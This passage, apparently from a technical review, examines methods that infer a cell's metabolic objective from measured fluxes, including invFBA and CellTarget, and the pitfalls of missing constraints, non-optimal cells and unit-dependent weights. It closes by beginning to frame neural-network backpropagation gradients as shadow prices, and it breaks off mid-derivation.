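The searches in ObjFind and BOSS can both get stuck at a local optimum, an answer better than any nearby but worse than the best one overall. BOSS therefore repeats its search from many random guesses and takes the most common result, which took hours to days even on small networks. Yang, Saunders and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Cellular Goals from High-Dimensional Biological Data*, later made the search for unknown reactions fast enough for models with up to 6,663 reactions, but the problem is still nonconvex, so it can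 still have local optima.

### From near-optimal fluxes to a linear program

*Mapping the landscape of metabolic goals of a cell* (Zhao, Stettner and colleagues, 2016) avoids local optima by changing the measure of fit. ObjFind and BOSS measure the distance between predicted and measured fluxes. The paper's method, invFBA, instead measures the optimality gap, which is how far the measured fluxes fall short of the best possible score on a candidate objective. Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Control and optimization methods in biomedical systems* (2016), gives the full derivation.

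Flux balance analysis maximises c · v subject to Sv = 0 and L ≤ v ≤ U, where L and U are the lower and upper limits on the fluxes. Write p for the prices of the metabolites, y for the prices of the lower limits and z for the prices of the upper limits. The dual problem is to minimise z · U − y · L subject to

Sᵀp − y + z = c, with y ≥ 0 and z ≥ 0.

Now take a measured set of fluxes x that is in steady state. Multiplying the dual constraint by x makes the metabolite prices drop out, because Sx = 0. What remains is c · x = z · x − y · x, and therefore

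z · U − y · L − c · x = z · (U − x) + y · (x − L).

The right side can't be negative. By the duality theorem, its smallest value over all valid prices equals the gap between the score of x and the best possible score. This gap is the sum of each flux's distance from its limits, weighted by the prices of those limits. For example, suppose the toy cell with the cap at 4 takes up 10 sugars but respires 3.4 of them instead of 3.33. It then grows by 6.6 and wastes 0.4 units of energy. At an energy price of 1/6, the waste lowers growth by 0.067 units, from 6.67 to 6.6.

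Since x is measured, these conditions are linear in the unknowns c, p, y and z, as in the inverse of any linear program. With several sets of measured fluxes, each set has its own prices and gap, but all sets share the same c. invFBA first minimises the sum of the gaps. This is a linear program, so a solver can find the global optimum efficiently, even for a large network.

Zhao and colleagues require the weights to add up to 1, because otherwise setting every weight to zero would give a gap of zero. The second step keeps the total gap at its minimum and minimises the sum of the weights' absolute values, a common way to favour solutions with few nonzero weights. An optional third step minimises the number of nonzero weights directly with integer programming, which is slower.

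The second step penalises negative weights, but it does not favour sparser objectives among those with no negative weights. If the weights add up to 1 and none is negative, their absolute values also add up to 1, however many there are, so growth alone ties with an equal mixture of growth and sugar uptake. Only the integer program penalises an objective for having many positive weights.

### Objectives that no flux can distinguish

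Even perfect measurements leave an ambiguity. Take any objective c and any list of numbers k, one for each metabolite, and form a new objective c + Sᵀk. Its score for a set of fluxes v is

(c + Sᵀk) · v = c · v + k · Sv = c · v,

because Sv = 0. The two objectives give the same score to every steady state, so they have the same optimum in every environment. Rewards for agents that act over time have a similar ambiguity.

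Zhao and colleagues illustrate invFBA with a network in which two descriptions of the objective fit the same fluxes. One reaction makes one unit of a metabolite, another makes two, and a third uses the metabolite up at a rate of at most 3. For a measured point inside the feasible region, invFBA gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3 to the two reactions that make the metabolite. By mass balance, that objective is the same as a weight of 1/3 on the reaction that uses it, so flux measurements cannot show whether the network maximises production or consumption.

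In the toy cell, adding the sugar balance to the energy balance gives

intake + 3 × respiration − 3 × growth − waste = 0.

Dividing by three and rearranging gives

growth = 1/3 × intake + respiration − 1/3 × waste.

The weights on each side add up to 1, as invFBA requires, even though the left side puts all its weight on growth and the right side puts none there. Apart from the minus sign on waste, the weights on the right are the shadow prices at an oxygen cap of 2, so reading them as goals would again mistake prices for values.

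The requirement that the weights add up to 1 also allows an objective that every steady state optimises. Half of the energy balance, 2 × respiration + 1/2 × fermentation − growth − 1/2 × waste, has weights that add up to 1, and its score is zero in every steady state. Any measured fluxes are therefore optimal for it, including those of a cell with no goal. This means the first step of invFBA, as published, can always reach a total gap of zero, so a perfect fit is not evidence that a cell optimises anything.

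Using the balances to eliminate some of the fluxes before looking for weights avoids both problems. In the toy cell, respiration, fermentation and growth determine intake and waste, so only those three need weights. Each objective then has only one description, apart from its overall scale. The choice of which fluxes to keep is still a convention, and eliminating growth would give a different description of the same goal.

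Objective variability analysis, which Zhao and colleagues adapted from a method for fluxes, finds the smallest and largest values each weight can take while the total gap stays at its minimum. These ranges can be infinite unless something removes the mass-balance ambiguity. In the toy cell, adding a multiple of the combined balance above to the objective can give growth any weight without changing the fit or the sum of the weights.

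In the thesis, Zhao keeps the ranges finite by also penalising the total size of the weights, and describes the procedure as heuristic. Zhao also sets a weight to zero if its reaction has no flux in any of the measurements, since such a weight could otherwise take almost any value. The reported ranges depend partly on these choices. Each range also describes only one weight, so Zhao and colleagues sometimes fix one weight and find the range of another to show how the two trade off.

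### Inverting the toy cell

Suppose a biologist knows the toy cell's reactions and limits but not its goal, and measures its fluxes in three environments. The first two are the ones from earlier, with oxygen capped at 2 and at 4. In the third, oxygen is capped at 4 and 10 sugars are available, but a missing vitamin limits growth to 4. Here the cell respires 2 sugars, uses 4 for growth and leaves the other 4 outside.

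The table compares the measured value of each candidate objective with the highest value the cell could have reached.

| Candidate objective | Oxygen cap 2 | Oxygen cap 4 | Growth limited to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermentation | 2.67 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Gross energy production | 10.67 of 16 | 13.33 of 22 | 8 of 22 |
| Respiration | 2 of 2 | 3.33 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Sugar uptake | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
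| Growth | 5.33 of 5.33 | 6.67 of 6.67 | 4 of 4 |

The low-oxygen fluxes rule out fermentation and gross energy production as the objective. A cell that maximised energy would ferment all 8 sugars that it can't respire and burn off the surplus energy. Growth, sugar uptake and respiration all fit perfectly, because each is as high as it can be. With more oxygen, the cell could respire 4 sugars but respires only 3.33, which rules out respiration. Sugar uptake fits both of these environments but not the third, where the cell takes up only 6 sugars although it could take up 10 and burn off the surplus.

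Growth is the only candidate in the table that fits all three environments, but mixtures of candidates fit too. With intake and waste eliminated as above and the weight on growth set to 1, the low-oxygen fluxes allow any weight of at least −2 on respiration and any weight from −0.5 to 1 on fermentation. The high-oxygen fluxes limit the weight on respiration to at most 1. The third environment lowers both upper limits to 0, so if the objective includes anything besides growth, it must penalize respiration, fermentation or both.

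One of the surviving objectives, minimising waste, fits perfectly because waste is zero in all three environments. But it predicts almost nothing, since a cell that took up no sugar would also waste nothing. Growth has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since a cell that maximised only growth could take up anything from 6 to 10 sugars in the third environment.

An objective of growth minus 0.2 times sugar uptake does better, because the measured fluxes are its only optimum in every environment. Any penalty on uptake between 0 and 1/3 would work equally well. Above 1/3, a low-oxygen cell would not take up all the available sugar, because one more unit of sugar adds only 1/3 to its growth. The biologist might conclude that the cell's objective includes a penalty on sugar uptake, but an unnoticed limit on uptake in the third environment would explain the same fluxes without one.

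### What invFBA found

Zhao and colleagues first tested invFBA on fluxes they had simulated in a large model of *E. coli*, with growth as the objective and glucose, succinate or glycerol as food. The two-step method gave growth the largest weight each time. It returned growth alone on succinate, 15 nonzero weights on glucose (0.77 on growth) and 3 on glycerol (0.71 on growth). The integer program returned growth alone for all three foods. Zhao and colleagues also recovered two other objectives, minimal glucose uptake and maximal flux through the enzyme that makes ATP, from fluxes simulated with those objectives.

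These tests were easy, because the fluxes were exact and were interpreted with the same model that produced them. Even so, in objective variability analysis, maximal succinate uptake explained the succinate fluxes as well as growth did. This is because, as in the toy cell, the best-growing cell takes up all the food it can when food limits growth. Preferring objectives with few weights doesn't distinguish the two either, because each needs only one.

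Zhao and colleagues then added noise to the simulated fluxes, keeping them in steady state. The largest possible weight on growth fell as the noise increased, dropping sharply when the noise was between 1% and 10% of the overall size of the fluxes. Above that range, the fluxes carried no useful information about the original objective.

A small error can mislead the method. The toy cell that wastes 0.4 units of energy grows 1% below the maximum, so growth has a gap of 0.067. Its sugar uptake is still exactly 10, which gives uptake a gap of zero, so minimising the gap would select uptake as the objective. The size of a gap also depends on the units of the flux. Zhao and colleagues note that growth is typically about 1 per hour in their models while glucose uptake is about 20 in its own units, and they warn against treating the size of a reaction's weight as a measure of its importance.

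They next used fluxes inferred from gene activity in a culture of the bacterium *Shewanella oneidensis* as it grew and ran short of food. With the integer program, they identified growth as the objective at every time point. The largest possible weight on secreting pyruvate tracked the amount the cells secreted over time. Zhao and colleagues warn that evolution need not have favoured pyruvate secretion as a goal, since the pyruvate may just be overflow.

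Some of the data came from an experiment in Richard Lenski's laboratory, in which populations of *E. coli* evolved on glucose for 50,000 generations. The ancestor and five of the evolved lines released less acetate than the other evolved lines. For the ancestor and every evolved line, invFBA found infinitely many objectives that fitted the measured fluxes, but growth alone was not one of them.

This doesn't show that growth was unimportant to these bacteria. Because the published program can reach a gap of zero for any steady state, growth passes its test as an objective only if the cells grow at exactly the model's maximum, and even a cell within 1% of that maximum would fail. How much the result matters depends on the size of the shortfall and whether it exceeds the measurement error.

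Zhao and colleagues also compared the possible weights on growth and respiration. The lines that released little acetate occupied a different region from the others, and this difference was robust to experimental error. For a given weight on growth, the maximum weight on respiration was lower in the low-acetate lines. Yet Zhao and colleagues interpret these lines as optimising respiration more strongly, which fits the acetate measurements but is hard to infer from the weights. The separation shows that the two groups have different fluxes, which the acetate measurements had already shown, but it is weaker evidence that they have different goals.

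Scarce data are a further problem. invFBA needs every flux in the model, but carbon-13 experiments measure only a few, so Zhao and colleagues used a reduced model for the evolved lines. In their commentary on the method, *What do cells actually want?* (2016), Feist and Palsson call the lack of large datasets perhaps the major hurdle.

### Many objectives for the same hamster cells

An objective can have a gap of zero and still predict the wrong fluxes, as minimal waste does in the toy cell. *CellTarget* (Monteiro, Morrissey and Kontoravdi, 2026) therefore returns to comparing fluxes directly. The method starts with a guess at the weights and solves the forward problem. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error between predicted and measured fluxes, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. It needs measurements of only some of the fluxes. Because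 it can get stuck at local optima, it runs from several starting points.

Monteiro and colleagues applied CellTarget to Chinese hamster ovary cells, which drug companies use to make antibodies. Growth is a less obvious goal for these cells than for bacteria. They studied one cell line that makes an antibody and one that doesn't, each while growing quickly and after growth had levelled off. They also varied which reactions could have a weight. The shortest list had six: growth, antibody production, and the exchange of lactate, glucose, asparagine and glutamine with the surroundings. The longest included every reaction in the model.

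The predicted fluxes matched the measurements well under all these conditions. Adding candidates did not improve the match, but it spread the weights over more reactions. When the list contained all measured exchanges with the surroundings, many weights were nearly equal, which Monteiro and colleagues attribute to a lack of identifiability and not to the cells' priorities.

The weights also depended on the model. For the antibody-producing cells during fast growth, a model with 144 reactions gave high weights to growth, antibody production and glutamine uptake, while a genome-scale model gave a large weight to glutamine uptake alone. Both models predicted the same measured fluxes about equally well. A biologist could therefore say that the cells pursue growth and antibody production or that they mainly take up glutamine, depending on the model.

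This disagreement goes beyond the mass-balance ambiguity, which concerns objectives that are equivalent within one network. The two models have different reactions and limits, so an objective can fit in one but not the other. The smaller model merges many reactions inside the cell, and Monteiro and colleagues suggest that spreading weight over several exchanges compensates for this.

The good predictions are also less impressive than they look, because CellTarget uses the measurements both to set limits on the fluxes in the forward problem and to score the predictions. Tight limits keep the predictions close to the data whatever the weights are. In many runs, the error barely fell after the first few rounds of adjustment. Monteiro and colleagues conclude that the constraints matter more than the objective for predicting fluxes.

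The form of the objective makes the weights harder to interpret. Ordinary flux balance analysis maximises a weighted sum, so a large positive weight favours a high flux. CellTarget offers four forms, three of which minimise a function of the weighted fluxes. In two of these, the norm and the sum of squares, a large weight penalises the flux. On a five-reaction test network, the three minimising forms gave different weights but all closely reproduced the fluxes.

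As a benchmark, Monteiro and colleagues ran a version of ObjFind on the same data. It tended to give every candidate the same weight, failed to finish some runs, and often predicted the fluxes of the antibody-producing cells poorly. CellTarget therefore predicts better, but a biologist can't tell from this which of its many sets of weights to believe.

### Weights that change during fermentation

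Wen, Papoutsakis and Ierapetritou (2025), in *Optimization-based framework with flux balance analysis (FBA) and metabolic pathway analysis (MPA)*, let the objective change over time. Their method, TIObjFind, finds fluxes that fit the data, then draws the network as a graph whose links show how much material flows from one reaction to another. For each product, it finds the smallest set of high-flux reactions whose removal would cut the route from sugar uptake to that product. The flows through this set determine the product's weight in the objective.

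Wen and colleagues applied the method to two species of *Clostridium* bacteria growing together and making alcohols from sugar. After 2.5 hours, acetate had a weight of 0.63 and isopropanol 0.15. By 32.3 hours, acetate's weight had fallen to 0.12 and isopropanol's had risen to 0.56. With these weights, the model's predictions matched the measured products almost exactly. A version that used only the first step, which they equate with ObjFind, fitted poorly in the final stage, especially for butanol.

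The better fit is expected, because TIObjFind derives the weights from flows already fitted to the data and updates them as the fermentation proceeds. When the culture makes more isopropanol, the weight on isopropanol rises. In a simpler test on one species, Wen and colleagues also used the measured product yields directly as weights, and these did about as well. The weights usefully summarize where the material goes, but showing that the bacteria's goal had changed would require ruling out a fixed goal under changing conditions, like the toy cell's.

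ObjFind's original result on *E. coli* is more persuasive in this respect because the weights stayed similar while the fluxes changed. Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend analysing several conditions together to find objectives that explain all of them. A single set of weights for the whole fermentation would probably fit the *Clostridium* data less well, but it would be a stronger test of whether the culture has a goal.

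### Probabilities in place of a single answer

*BO4IO* (2024) uses Bayesian optimisation to estimate the weights on several common cellular objectives, rather than choosing one objective, and reports how uncertain those weights are. This helps when the data leave a range of plausible weights, but the modeller still has to choose which objectives to include.

*Constraint-based inverse modeling of metabolic networks* (2017) drops the assumption that the cell is exactly at an optimum. It uses the measured fluxes to infer a probability for every possible pattern of fluxes, with an adjustable quantity that acts like temperature in physics. At zero temperature, only the highest-scoring patterns remain, as in ordinary flux balance analysis, while higher temperatures also give lower-scoring ones some probability. A cell that grows slightly below its maximum can then still count as evidence that growth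 is its objective, even though a test for exact optimality would reject that objective.

Lin and colleagues find no consensus on which method is best. Flux measurements are also unavailable for most species, so many researchers now start from gene activity or other data that are easier to collect. One such method, SCOOTI, calculates the best fluxes for producing each metabolite on its own, then uses regression to find the mixture of these that comes closest to the fluxes estimated for a particular cell. The resulting weights distinguished resting cells from dividing ones, which is useful for classifying cells, but they could differ in this way even if neither type of cell were maximising anything.

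## Wrong objectives and missing constraints in cell models

If a model omits one of a cell's constraints, or the cell is not at its optimum, an inverse method still produces weights, but the error distorts them. Biologists have documented both problems in real cells, and in most cases they have an experiment or calculation that reveals the mistake.

### Evidence for and against growth maximisation

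Growth is the usual objective because natural selection favours cells that multiply faster. In 2002, Ibarra, Edwards and Palsson tested this by letting *E. coli* evolve for 100 to 700 generations on each of six foods. They used flux balance analysis to predict the ratio of oxygen to food that would give the most growth. *The Ability of Flux Balance Analysis to Predict Evolution of Central Metabolism* (Harcombe, Delaney and colleagues, 2013) reports that the cells stayed at the predicted ratio or evolved towards it on five of the foods, and moved away from it on the sixth. The experiment measured what the cells took up and released, but not the fluxes inside them.

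*Systematic evaluation of objective functions for predicting intracellular fluxes in Escherichia coli* (Schuetz, Kuepfer and Sauer, 2007) compared internal fluxes measured in six conditions with the predictions of 11 objectives, each with and without additional constraints. No single objective fitted all six conditions. When glucose was plentiful and the cells could respire, maximising ATP per unit of flux fitted best. This objective rewards energy production and penalises the use of enzymes. When a nutrient was scarce, it was nearly useless without extra constraints, and maximising growth or ATP per unit of food worked better. When the cells could not respire, the main objectives all fitted about equally well because the network left the cells few options.

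Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012), in *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, then looked for a combination of objectives that would cover every condition. They tried 54 objectives on 44 sets of *E. coli* fluxes and found five that fitted some of them. No pair of the five explained all 44 sets, but high ATP yield, high growth yield and low total flux together did. These three objectives conflict, so the best a cell can do is reach a Pareto surface, where improving one objective makes another worse. On axes scaled from 0 to 1, all 44 sets lay within about 0.025 of the surface.

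This evidence for three goals is weaker than it seems. The researchers picked the three objectives because they fitted these data, and adding an objective generally enlarges the surface, so fluxes are more likely to lie near it. However, random fluxes lay much further away, even after the researchers excluded wasteful cycles and very low growth yields. Mutants of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* with strongly altered fluxes were also further from the surface than normal cells, as expected if evolution had brought normal cells close to it. But *E. coli* occupied different parts of the surface in different conditions, so the surface does not give a single set of weights for the objectives.

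Harcombe and colleagues examined how fluxes had evolved in ten of Lenski's *E. coli* populations, the source of the evolved lines in the invFBA study, after 50,000 generations on glucose. The cells grew 45% faster than their ancestor, but the growth yield implied by their fluxes had fallen by an average of 0.8% from its near-optimal starting point. In seven populations that evolved on lactate, a poor food, this yield rose by 8% relative to the maximum. Of all 23 populations studied, including six with deleted genes, 19 ended up further from the trade-off surface than they began.

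Starting yield seemed to matter most. All nine populations that began at about 80% or 90% of the maximum yield improved, while 13 of the 14 that began at 95% or more declined. However, a population at 98% has little room to improve, so some of this pattern would appear even if selection did not act on yield.

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "growth". Flux balance analysis usually takes the rate of food uptake as given, so maximising growth means maximising growth per unit of food. Lenski's flasks selected for fast growth, which the cells achieved largely by taking up glucose faster. In the toy cell with an oxygen cap of 4, raising the sugar supply from 10 to 14 increases growth from 6.67 to 8.67 but lowers yield, the growth per unit of sugar, from 0.67 to 0.62. Someone who looked only at yield would conclude that growth had become less important to the cell.

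Cells do not always maximise their growth rate. *Resource allocation and metabolism* (Basan, 2018) describes simple genetic changes, such as deleting a regulator called Cra, that make *E. coli* grow substantially faster on many foods. Laboratory evolution helps to distinguish a wrong objective from a missing constraint, because the experimenter knows what the environment selects for and can compare fluxes before and after the cells evolve.

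### A missing protein limit can look like a goal

Fast-growing cells release usable by-products such as acetate even when oxygen is available, a behaviour called overflow. Basan notes that standard flux balance analysis does not predict overflow, so modellers usually impose it. They could easily mistake it for a goal, and maximal acetate yield was one of the five objectives that fitted some of the 44 sets of fluxes. A model that limits protein does not need such a goal.

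To see how, give the toy cell as much oxygen as it can use but only 48 units of protein. Each unit of respiration needs 8 units of protein, each unit of fermentation needs 1 and each unit of growth needs 2. The new constraint is

8r + f + 2g ≤ 48.

Respiration makes four units of energy per sugar, so it needs two units of protein per unit of energy, while fermentation needs one. This matches Basan's estimate that fermentation in *E. coli* makes roughly twice as much ATP per unit of protein as respiration does.

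| | 10 sugars | 18 sugars | 40 sugars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 6.67 | 9 | 12 |
| Respiration | 3.33 | 3 | 0 |
| Fermentation | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Sugar left outside | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Price of sugar | 2/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Price of protein | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With 10 sugars, the cell has protein to spare and only respires. At 12 sugars, all its protein is in use. Beyond that, the cell can grow faster only by replacing some respiration with fermentation, which uses more sugar but frees protein for growth. From 36 sugars up, it only ferments, and extra sugar has no value.

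Suppose a biologist measures the cell's fluxes at 18 sugars and interprets them with a model that has no protein limit. In that model the cell could grow at a rate of 12 by respiration alone, so a measured rate of 9 rules out growth as the sole objective. An objective of growth plus half of fermentation fits perfectly, because the cell scores 9 + 3 = 12 and no allocation in the model scores higher. The same objective also fits at 10 sugars. The biologist would conclude that the cell values a unit of fermentation half as much as a unit of growth, although growth is its only objective. The data contradict this conclusion only when sugar is very plentiful. At 40 sugars, for example, the cell scores 24, but the model allows 26.67.

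A more direct remedy is to vary the suspected limit. If the protein budget falls from 48 to 36, the toy cell starts to ferment at a growth rate of 6 instead of 8. If a cap on oxygen were causing the fermentation, losing spare protein would not move this threshold.

Basan, Hui and colleagues (2015) ran this kind of test in *Overflow metabolism in E. coli results from efficient proteome allocation*. Acetate release began at a lower growth rate when they made *E. coli* produce large amounts of useless protein, and at a higher growth rate when they removed the proteins of the flagella, which the cell uses to swim. The cells making useless protein were also large and grew slowly, so they should have had oxygen and membrane area to spare, yet they kept releasing acetate.

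These results favour a protein limit over limits on oxygen or membrane area. They do not rule out a limit on how densely molecules can pack into the cell, because in this model that limit has the same mathematical form as the protein limit. De Groot and colleagues also argue that a cap on one reaction's rate can't be the underlying cause of overflow, because the cell could raise that rate by making more of the reaction's enzyme, unless something limits enzymes too.

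The size of fermentation's advantage is less certain. *Understanding and mathematical modelling of cellular resource allocation in microorganisms* puts fermentation's protein cost per ATP at about 67% of respiration's, rather than half. With that figure, the toy cell would overflow only once the sugar supply passed 14.4. Zeng and Yang (2019), in *Modelling overflow metabolism in Escherichia coli with flux balance analysis*, added a single protein constraint with three cost parameters to flux balance analysis to capture how much acetate different strains release.

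*Overflow metabolism originates from growth optimization and cell heterogeneity* argues that respiration is the more protein-efficient pathway when nutrients are poor, and fermentation when they are rich. It also argues that each cell uses only one pathway, and that the gradual shift between pathways seen in a culture comes from differences between cells. If that is right, the fluxes measured in a culture can be a mixture that no single cell uses, and an objective inferred from them would be that of an average cell that does not exist.

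### Prices when enzymes have a cost

The products of a running reaction are worth exactly as much as its ingredients unless the model limits protein, in which case they must be worth more, and the difference equals the value of the protein in the enzyme. In the toy cell at 18 sugars, a unit of energy is worth 7/24, so respiration turns sugar worth 1/6 into energy worth 7/6. The gain of 1 equals the value of the 8 units of protein that respiration uses, at 1/8 each.

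*How enzyme economy shapes metabolic fluxes* (Liebermeister, 2014) makes this a general rule. Unless a reaction benefits the cell directly, its products must have a higher value than its ingredients. A cycle of reactions that only returns to its starting molecule can't meet this condition, because value can't rise at every step and end where it began. Researchers can therefore use the rule to identify wasteful cycles without knowing the exact cost of each enzyme.

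Liebermeister's later lectures, *Metabolic value theory* (2023), use the same balance to describe cells that are not at an optimum. If an enzyme adds more value than making it uses up, the cell would benefit from making more of it, and if it adds less, the cell has too much. Modellers can therefore check each enzyme separately. But the values still come from an assumed objective, so a mismatch could mean that the cell has misallocated its protein or that the modeller has chosen the wrong objective.

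These rules can also cover more realistic models of enzymes. *Mathematical properties of optimal fluxes in cellular reaction networks at balanced growth* (Dourado, Liebermeister and colleagues, 2023) uses growth balance analysis, in which an enzyme's speed depends on the concentrations of the molecules around it. The paper compares each reaction's marginal effect on growth with the burden of making the protein it needs. The equations are nonlinear, and large models of this kind are still hard to solve.

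In the table above, the price of sugar falls from 2/3 to 1/6 and then to 0. Yamagishi and Hatakeyama solve a similar model with two pathways and one shared resource, and find the same three stages. As one nutrient becomes plentiful, other resources become scarce and limit growth instead, a general pattern they call the global constraint principle.

### Weights without a common unit

The weights in an objective multiply fluxes that have different units. Zhao and colleagues gave typical values of 1 for growth and 20 for glucose uptake. If both weights are 0.5, growth contributes 0.5 to the objective and uptake contributes 10. If uptake were measured in micromoles, its flux would be 1,000 times larger, so its weight would have to be 1,000 times smaller to describe the same preference. Requiring the weights to add up to 1 does not solve the problem, because the sum also depends on the units.

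For this reason, some published weights on ATP are easy to misread as measures of how important energy is to the cell. *Identification of Metabolic Engineering Targets through Analysis of Optimal and Sub-Optimal Routes* gives ATP 20 times the weight of growth in *E. coli*, but reports that its results hardly depend on the exact figure. *Cellular determinants of metabolite concentration ranges* gives ATP synthesis a weight of 0.1 when combining it with total flux, to compensate for the different sizes of the two quantities.

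Schuetz and colleagues avoided the problem in 2007 by comparing predicted and measured fluxes as split ratios. A split ratio is the share of a metabolite that goes down a particular branch of the network, so it always lies between 0 and 1. For objectives, the 2012 study by Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues divided each score by the best attainable one. This makes weights easier to compare within one environment, but the best attainable score changes between environments. The toy cell's maximum growth is 5.33 with an oxygen cap of 2 and 6.67 with a cap of 4, so an unchanged weight on growth would appear to rise by 25% after scaling. An exchange rate with its units is safer to report, such as how many millimoles of ATP the cell would give up for a 1% increase in growth.

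### Cells that have not re-optimised

Deleting a gene immediately changes what a cell can do, but the cell's regulation evolved with that gene in place. In 2002, Segrè, Vitkup and Church therefore proposed minimisation of metabolic adjustment, which predicts that a mutant's fluxes will be as close as possible to those before the deletion, even if other fluxes would give more growth. Chiu and Segre (2008) note that assuming optimal growth sometimes gives poor predictions for perturbed cells. Snitkin and Segre (2008) compared predictions with measured fluxes from 13 yeast mutants and found that the choice of criterion greatly affected accuracy.

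Suppose damage suddenly lowers the toy cell's respiration cap from 4 to 2, with 10 sugars and no protein limit. The cell would grow fastest, at 5.33, by fermenting 2.67 sugars. If the cell instead moves to the allocation closest to its old one, it ferments only 1.07, grows at 4.53 and leaves 2.4 sugars outside. If a biologist inferred an objective from these fluxes, growth minus half of fermentation would fit perfectly. The cell would seem to avoid fermentation, when it just hasn't adjusted to the damage.

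This prediction's distance covers only respiration, fermentation and growth. Including intake and waste would raise the predicted growth to 5.05. Minimising adjustment avoids assuming optimal growth, but the modeller must choose which fluxes to count and in what units.

Letting mutants evolve gives them time to re-optimise. Harcombe and colleagues analysed two populations for each of three gene deletions, after about 600 to 800 generations on glucose. Growth had increased by 172% overall, but only the populations missing *ppc* had moved towards the maximum growth yield, while the others had moved away from it. Faster growth therefore did not guarantee that the fluxes would approach those predicted by maximising yield.

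### Cells that hedge

A cell that lives in changing conditions may benefit from fluxes that are slightly worse now but easier to adjust later. Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues found that fluxes can vary widely at a small distance below the trade-off surface. With plentiful glucose and oxygen, the flux through one enzyme could range from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram of cells per hour without changing that distance. Yet the strains they examined all had similar fluxes. The researchers calculated that these measured fluxes would need smaller changes than fluxes on the surface to adjust to growth in four other conditions.

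They then tested this explanation on *E. coli* that had evolved for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate. Some cells had become quick to switch to acetate, while others grew fast on glucose but switched slowly. If hedging explains the fluxes, the fast switchers' fluxes on glucose should be closer to their fluxes on acetate. Measurements of 15 clones confirmed this, and the slow switchers needed larger flux changes than their ancestor. The two types did not differ in the flux changes needed for conditions outside the experiment. This is good evidence for hedging because it tests a prediction on cells that were not in the original analysis.

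When growing on glucose, the fast switchers ran more flux through the tricarboxylic acid cycle, a central part of respiration. Inferring an objective from their glucose fluxes alone could therefore give weight to the cycle itself, when its benefit comes the next time the food changes. To avoid this error, the modeler has to include in the objective all the environments the cell encounters, how often they occur, and what the cell loses by switching between them.

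Protein measurements also suggest that cells prepare for other conditions. Basan notes that *E. coli* growing on poor foods makes many transporters for absent foods, which uses protein and slows growth. Hu, Schroeder and Lercher (2023), in *Proteome efficiency of metabolic pathways in Escherichia coli*, estimated the minimum protein each pathway needs. The cells made close to the minimum for protein production and amino acid synthesis, but much more for transporters and central carbon metabolism. Preparation would explain where the excess occurs, but Basan also considers that the cell's regulation may be too crude to avoid it.

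### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose a cell can be in one of three states and can't mix them. On two objectives, the first state scores 10 and 0, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. No other state beats the third on both objectives, so it is a reasonable compromise. But if the objectives are combined in a weighted sum, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, the first or second state always scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. An inverse method that allows only such weighted sums would find no objective that explains the compromise.

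In ordinary flux balance analysis, the feasible set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two feasible flux distributions is also feasible, so the cell could reach 5 and 5 by mixing the extreme states. More realistic models can lose this property. Liebermeister notes that the feasible set can become non-convex when thermodynamics determines which way reactions run. Dourado and colleagues point out that realistic enzyme kinetics also generally make the problem non-convex, with several local optima.

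An objective can be non-convex even when the set of possible fluxes is convex. ATP per unit of flux, for example, is non-convex because it is a ratio. Schuetz and colleagues therefore worried in 2007 that their solver had found only local optima. They rewrote the objective as a weighted combination of two convex terms and searched around their solutions, but found no better ones.

Setting a minimum for one objective and maximising the other can find the missing compromises. In the example, requiring at least 4 on the first objective and maximising the second selects the balanced state. Another approach is to measure a cell's distance from the whole trade-off surface, as Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues did. This can show that the cell is close to some optimal compromise, but not how much of one objective it would trade for another.

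### Prediction without the right goal

Many users of flux balance analysis would reply that they use it to make predictions, not to discover a cell's goal. *Predictive Potential of Flux Balance Analysis of Saccharomyces cerevisiae* (García Sánchez, Vargas García and Torres Sáez, 2012) describes the method's main purpose as predicting fluxes, with an objective chosen to give good estimates. The method often does well by that standard. *Predicting internal cell fluxes at sub-optimal growth* (2015) calls it extremely successful at predicting how fast *E. coli* grows on different media and which genes it needs to survive.

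*Accurate prediction of flux distributions compatible with metabolite concentration effects* reports an average correlation of 0.85 between an optimisation model's predictions and measured fluxes across 17 *E. coli* knockout strains, and 0.81 across 62 conditions in yeast. Some of this agreement comes from mass balance, which links the fluxes along a pathway whatever the objective is.

The reply holds when the aim is to predict fluxes in conditions like those used to build and test the model, but not when someone treats the objective as the cell's goal. A wrong objective can still give accurate predictions if the constraints compensate for it. Schuetz and colleagues could make growth maximisation fit the fluxes of well-aerated cells only by limiting oxygen uptake to 5 to 7 millimoles per gram per hour, well below the measured limits of 11.5 to about 15.

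Predictions can also fail when the model leaves out what the cell is selected for. In *Understanding the Adaptive Growth Strategy of Lactobacillus plantarum by In Silico Optimisation*, Teusink, Wiersma and colleagues (2009) note that flux balance analysis predicted the wrong products for this bacterium, which makes lactate even when glucose is scarce and another pathway would give a higher yield. For *E. coli*, Harcombe and colleagues concluded that a model that maximises yield could predict either a population's starting fluxes or the direction in which they would evolve, but not both.

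## Prices of activations, features and experts inside a neural network

Someone with a copy of a trained neural network has its complete equations and weights, so they can calculate prices inside it exactly, whereas a biologist pricing metabolites has to guess some of the cell's constraints. Training software already calculates the network's internal prices at every step, as gradients.

### Backpropagated gradients as shadow prices

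A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on as its activations. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures the error in the final output. Backpropagation determines which way to adjust them by working backwards from the loss to calculate its derivative, or gradient, with respect to every activation and weight.

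Le Cun (1988), in *A Theoretical Framework for Back-Propagation*, derived this procedure from a constrained optimisation problem. Write x_k for the activations of layer k, W_k for its weights and F_k for its nonlinear function. The problem is to minimise the loss C(x_N) subject to one equation for each layer:

x_k = F_k(W_k x_{k−1}).

Each equation gets a list of multipliers, B_k, with one multiplier per activation. The Lagrangian adds the constraints, weighted by their multipliers, to the loss:

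C(x_N) + Σ B_k · (F_k(W_k x_{k−1}) − x_k).

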